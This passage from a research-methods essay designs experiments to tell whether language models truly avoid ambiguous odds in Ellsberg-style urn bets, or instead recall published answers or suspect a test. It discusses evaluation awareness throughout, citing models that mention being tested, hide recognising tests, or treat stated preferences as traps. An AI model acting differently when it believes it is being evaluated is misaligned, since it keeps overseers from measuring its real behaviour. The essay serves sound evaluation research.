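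The bonus also needs an explanation, because a model might take the extra $5 as a sign that the unknown urn has worse odds. Lin cites an experiment in which a model made a similar inference. It learned that a product cost $8 instead of $5 and inferred that competitors' prices had also changed. The hinge story can include an ordinary reason for the bonus, such as cheaper delivery, and the urn prompt can include a coin toss that decided which urn pays more.

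### What each account predicts

The table shows which option a model should usually choose under each of four accounts. "Known" means the urn or crate with the stated mix. An asterisk marks a prediction that at least two accounts in the same row share.

| Condition | Real attitude | Recall of the human answer | Recall of the expected-utility answer | Trap suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous urns, plain request | Known* | Known* | Unknown | Known* |
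| Famous urns, announced test | Known* | Known* | Unknown | Known* |
| Disguised, plain request | Known | Unknown* | Unknown* | Unknown* |
| Disguised, announced test | Known* | Unknown* | Unknown* | Known* |
| Disguised, named as Ellsberg's | Known* | Known* | Unknown | Known* |
| Disguised, wrong name | Known* | Unknown* | Unknown* | Known* |
| Two-ball bet, famous urns | Unknown* | Known | Unknown* | Unknown* |

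These predictions assume that the disguise prevents recall and that a plain, disguised request arouses no suspicion. They also assume that either a real aversion or a suspicion would outweigh $5, and that a model with no other reason to prefer one option picks the one with the higher average payoff.

When the prompt uses the famous urns and a plain request, three of the four accounts predict that the model will choose the known urn. Only the account in which the model recalls the expected-utility answer predicts that it will choose the $105 option. The published urn experiments used similar prompts, so their results can't settle which account is right.

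Announcing a test doesn't change any prediction for the famous urns. A model that already picks the known urn in nearly every run also can't pick it much more often. The experimenter therefore has to look for the announcement's effect in the disguised stories.

The condition that combines a disguised story with a plain request is the only one in which a real attitude toward ambiguity predicts a different choice from all three other accounts. The model has no famous answer to recall and no reason to suspect a trap, so those three accounts predict that it will take the extra $5.

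If the note mentions a test, a model can become suspicious again even though the story is unfamiliar, and it should then choose the counted crate more often. A model with a real attitude to ambiguity should choose that crate with or without the note, and a model that depends on recall should still choose the other crate.

Ellsberg's name can lead a model to choose the counted crate through either recall or suspicion. The wrong name also suggests an experiment but isn't associated with any published answer about urns. If only the right name leads the model to choose the counted crate, the likely cause is recall. If both names have the same effect, the model is probably reacting to the experiment. It may suspect a trap or be following a learned script. If it is following a script, the name of a psychology experiment should affect its choice more than a note about a routine quality test.

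In the two-ball bet, only recall of the human answer and a broad habit of avoiding options with missing odds predict that the model will choose the known urn. The $5 helps here too, because it breaks the tie for a maxmin chooser who thinks the unknown urn may be evenly split. Unlike recall, the habit should also appear in the disguised stories.

Each account predicts a different pattern over the seven conditions, but some of the distinctions are fragile. Real attitude and trap suspicion differ only in the plain hinge story. If that story still looks like a test, a suspicious model chooses the counted crate there too, and the two accounts predict the same choices in every condition.

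Recall of the expected-utility answer poses a different problem, because a model that is truly neutral about ambiguity would also choose the unknown option in every row. This kind of recall can be detected only if it hides an aversion to ambiguity. In that case, the model would choose the unknown urn in Ellsberg's problem, where it can recall the theory's answer, but the counted crate in the hinge story, where it can't.

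### How many answers, and from how many stories

Suppose each cell contains 160 answers, about as many as in most of Bose's, and the share choosing the known option falls from 95% with the famous urns to 60% with a disguised story. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.95 × 0.05/160 + 0.60 × 0.40/160) ≈ 0.042

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 8 points. The measured fall was 35 points, so the true fall could plausibly be anywhere from 27 to 43 points, which looks conclusive.

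But if all 160 disguised answers come from the hinge story, the margin shows only how precisely the experimenter has measured this model's response to that story. Lin warns that margins are too narrow when researchers count one model's outputs as separate participants.

The experimenter needs many stories to draw conclusions about disguises in general. Suppose the fall varies between stories with a standard deviation of 25 points, so that some stories produce almost no fall and others produce one of 60 points or more. The table shows the margin of error for the average fall when the experimenter divides the same 160 answers per cell among different numbers of stories.

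| Disguised stories | Answers per story | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160 | about 50 points |
| 8 | 20 | about 19 points |
| 40 | 4 | about 11 points |
| 160 | 1 | about 9 points |

With one story, the margin of error is wider than the 35-point fall, and collecting a million more answers to that story would barely reduce it. The experimenter would not know this, because results from one story can't show how much results differ between stories. Bose's comparisons of textbook and invented scenarios have this weakness.

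Using the same stories with and without the test announcement makes the comparison more sensitive. Garg and colleagues compared each request's outcomes under two notes and counted only the requests whose outcome changed. Suppose a model answers each of 40 hinge-like stories once without the announcement and once with it. Its choice stays the same in 25 stories, switches to the known option in 12, and switches away from it in three. If the announcement had no effect, switches in either direction would be equally likely, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 3 would occur about 3.5% of the time.

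Collecting answers from a model costs little, so researchers can easily try dozens of prompts and report the one that gives a striking result. Lin recommends that researchers register their plans in advance. For an urn experiment, the plan should list the stories, the comparisons and the rules for excluding answers.

### Asking about recognition after the choice

The experimenter also needs to check whether the disguise worked, by asking the model which experiment, if any, the task resembles (a recognition probe). This question has to come after the choice, because asking it earlier would alert the model that the task may be a known experiment and make the plain condition close to the named one.

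Researchers can ask the model about the task in the same conversation or in a fresh one. Liu and colleagues asked after the model had completed the study materials, while *Benchmarking large language model agent societies* asked outside the session, showing the model only the instructions. A question in the same conversation is closer to the choice, but the model can then use its own answer as a clue, and may see the resemblance to Ellsberg more easily because it has just chosen the counted crate. A fresh conversation avoids this problem, but it shows only whether the model can recognise the task, not whether it did so while choosing.

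A model that answers "no" may still have learned the usual result without the name of the experiment, as gpt-oss-120B may have done with Knobe's study. It may also have recognised the problem without reporting it, as the models Heidari and colleagues probed may have done with tests.

A "yes" is ambiguous too, because the question may prompt the model to search for a resemblance it had not noticed. Asking the same question about invented problems with no famous source gives a baseline. If a model answers "yes" for 20% of those, a 25% rate for the hinge story is little cause for concern, but an 80% rate means the disguise has failed. The probe is therefore best used in a pilot study to choose stories for the main experiment.

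### Why aware runs should stay in the data

Dropping runs that contain remarks such as "this is probably a test", and analysing the rest as if they came from an unsuspecting model, can change the result. In *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values bias their answers, runs in which the model mentioned being tested were somewhat less biased than the others, so removing them would have raised the measured bias. Adding an explicit note about evaluation also reduced bias greatly. Because the researchers controlled which runs got the note, that comparison is much better evidence of an effect than the difference between runs in which the model happened to mention a test and runs in which it did not.

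Dropping the runs that mention a test can mislead even when awareness has no effect on any choice. Suppose a model completes 160 runs. In 80 of them it reasons briefly and takes the known urn, and in the other 80 it compares the payoffs at length and takes the unknown urn. Longer reasoning gives the model more chances to mention a test, so it does so in 40 of the long runs but only eight of the short ones. Without those 48 runs, the model appears to choose the known urn 64% of the time (72 of 112 runs), although it chose that urn in half of all the runs.

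The problem gets worse when the conditions lose different numbers of runs. Bose had a similar problem when asking gpt-oss-120B to divide points between members of two groups. In one version, the model refused 23.8% of the time without an assigned personality and about 2% of the time with one. Because refusals had filtered the two sets of remaining answers differently, Bose treated the refusals as the main finding. If half the prompts in an urn experiment told the model it was being tested, that half would probably lose more runs.

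A filter for aware runs will also miss many of them. *Value Leakage* found higher awareness scores in Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning than in summaries of it, and outside researchers often see only the summaries. The main analysis should therefore keep every valid answer and compare runs by assigned condition. Results for aware and unaware runs can be reported separately as descriptive data.

### Instructions that changed the answers

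Prompt features unrelated to recall or suspicion can also change choices. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested several such features on GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B.

In the first set of tasks, the model divided 100 points 25 times, either between two assets that each had a 50% chance of paying out or between itself and another player. The researchers scored its consistency from 0 to 1, where 1 means that one stable set of preferences could explain all its choices. The second set consisted of four games about sharing, cooperation and risk. None of the tasks involved unknown odds.

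| Change to the protocol | Effect on consistency | Effect on choices in the games |
|---|---|---|
| Assigning a persona, such as an age or occupation | None significant | Significant in 36% of comparisons |
| Asking all 25 questions in one prompt | Large fall for Llama and Qwen, almost none for the others | Not tested |
| Offering multiple choice instead of an open answer | Fall for Llama and Qwen only | Significant in 55% of comparisons |
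| Varying the temperature from 0 to 1 | None significant | Not tested |
| Removing the payment rule | Very small | Not tested |
| Multiplying the stakes by up to 1,000 | Fall for Qwen | Not tested |
| Removing the worked example | None for risk, small changes for sharing | Not tested |

Putting all the questions in one prompt had the largest effect on consistency. Qwen's score on the investment task fell from 0.980 to 0.739, and Llama's from 0.953 to 0.841. Multiple choice matters more for an urn experiment, because it changed what even the larger models chose in some of the games. Wang, Yao and colleagues suggest that a list of options may activate memories from training or help a model infer the experiment's purpose. These are the two artifacts the urn experiment is meant to measure.

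They recommend open-ended answers wherever possible. The urn experiment could follow this advice by asking the model, in some conversations, how much the unknown urn would have to pay before the model preferred it. They also recommend using the default temperature and no persona, and reporting how many answers were invalid.

Two of their practices fit the urn design less well. They prefer to ask a series of questions one at a time in the same conversation, as experimenters do with people. But Lin points out that a model's earlier replies shape its later ones, so agreement between replies may come from the conversation rather than a stable preference. The bets on the two colours should therefore stay in separate conversations. The investment prompts also told the model to act as "a human decision maker", which with Ellsberg's urns would encourage it to give the published human answer.

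### Test cues that nobody can remove

A critic could object that no bet on coloured balls, or even on hinges, looks entirely like a real request. Every condition would then contain a hint of a test, so the plain request would not be a true baseline.

The objection is correct about the prompts, but the design only needs the strength of the cues to differ between conditions. If suspicion of a test drives the choice, models should choose the known option more often under the announced test than under the plain request, with the logging note perhaps in between. Keeping revealing words out of the prompts still helps. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (2026) used automated checks to do this, then searched the models' reasoning for references to a test. It found none in 35,095 pieces of reasoning from one model and 37 in 44,240 from another. But a model may suspect a test without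 mentioning it, so the experiment still needs to vary the cues.

Experimental economists use a similar method with people, who may try to please the experimenter. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) deliberately strengthened the hint by telling some participants that the researchers expected them to do more of something than they normally would, and others that the researchers expected less. Across eleven tasks, including an investment with unknown odds, the two groups differed by an average of only 0.13 standard deviations. A stronger version, which told participants they would "do us a favor" by complying, produced a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations.

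The same method could bound the effect of hidden cues in the hinge story. Suppose a model takes the counted crate in 80% of plain requests, in 86% when told that the experimenter expects this choice more often than usual, and in 72% when told that the experimenter expects it less often than usual. If any hint hidden in the plain request is weaker than these open statements, the share without a hint lies between 72% and 86%, so the model would prefer the counted crate even without a hint. A range from 30% to 95% would not show whether the model has this preference.

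As de Quidt and colleagues explain, these limits hold only if participants generally comply with the stated wish and the statement is at least as informative as the hidden hint. Models might meet neither condition. Some models in Højmark and colleagues' transcripts treated a stated preference as a trap, and a model that has identified Ellsberg's experiment may give its own guess more weight than a sentence in the prompt.

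If the model's choices stay the same at every strength of cue, that could also mean either that suspecting a test doesn't affect them or that the model was already certain it was being tested before it read the note. Scoring the prompts with a method like EvalDetectBench's would help to tell these apart. If the plain hinge stories score much lower than the announced tests and the choices still don't change, suspicion is an unlikely explanation. If both score near the maximum, the note didn't raise suspicion, and the experimenter needs stories that look less like tests.
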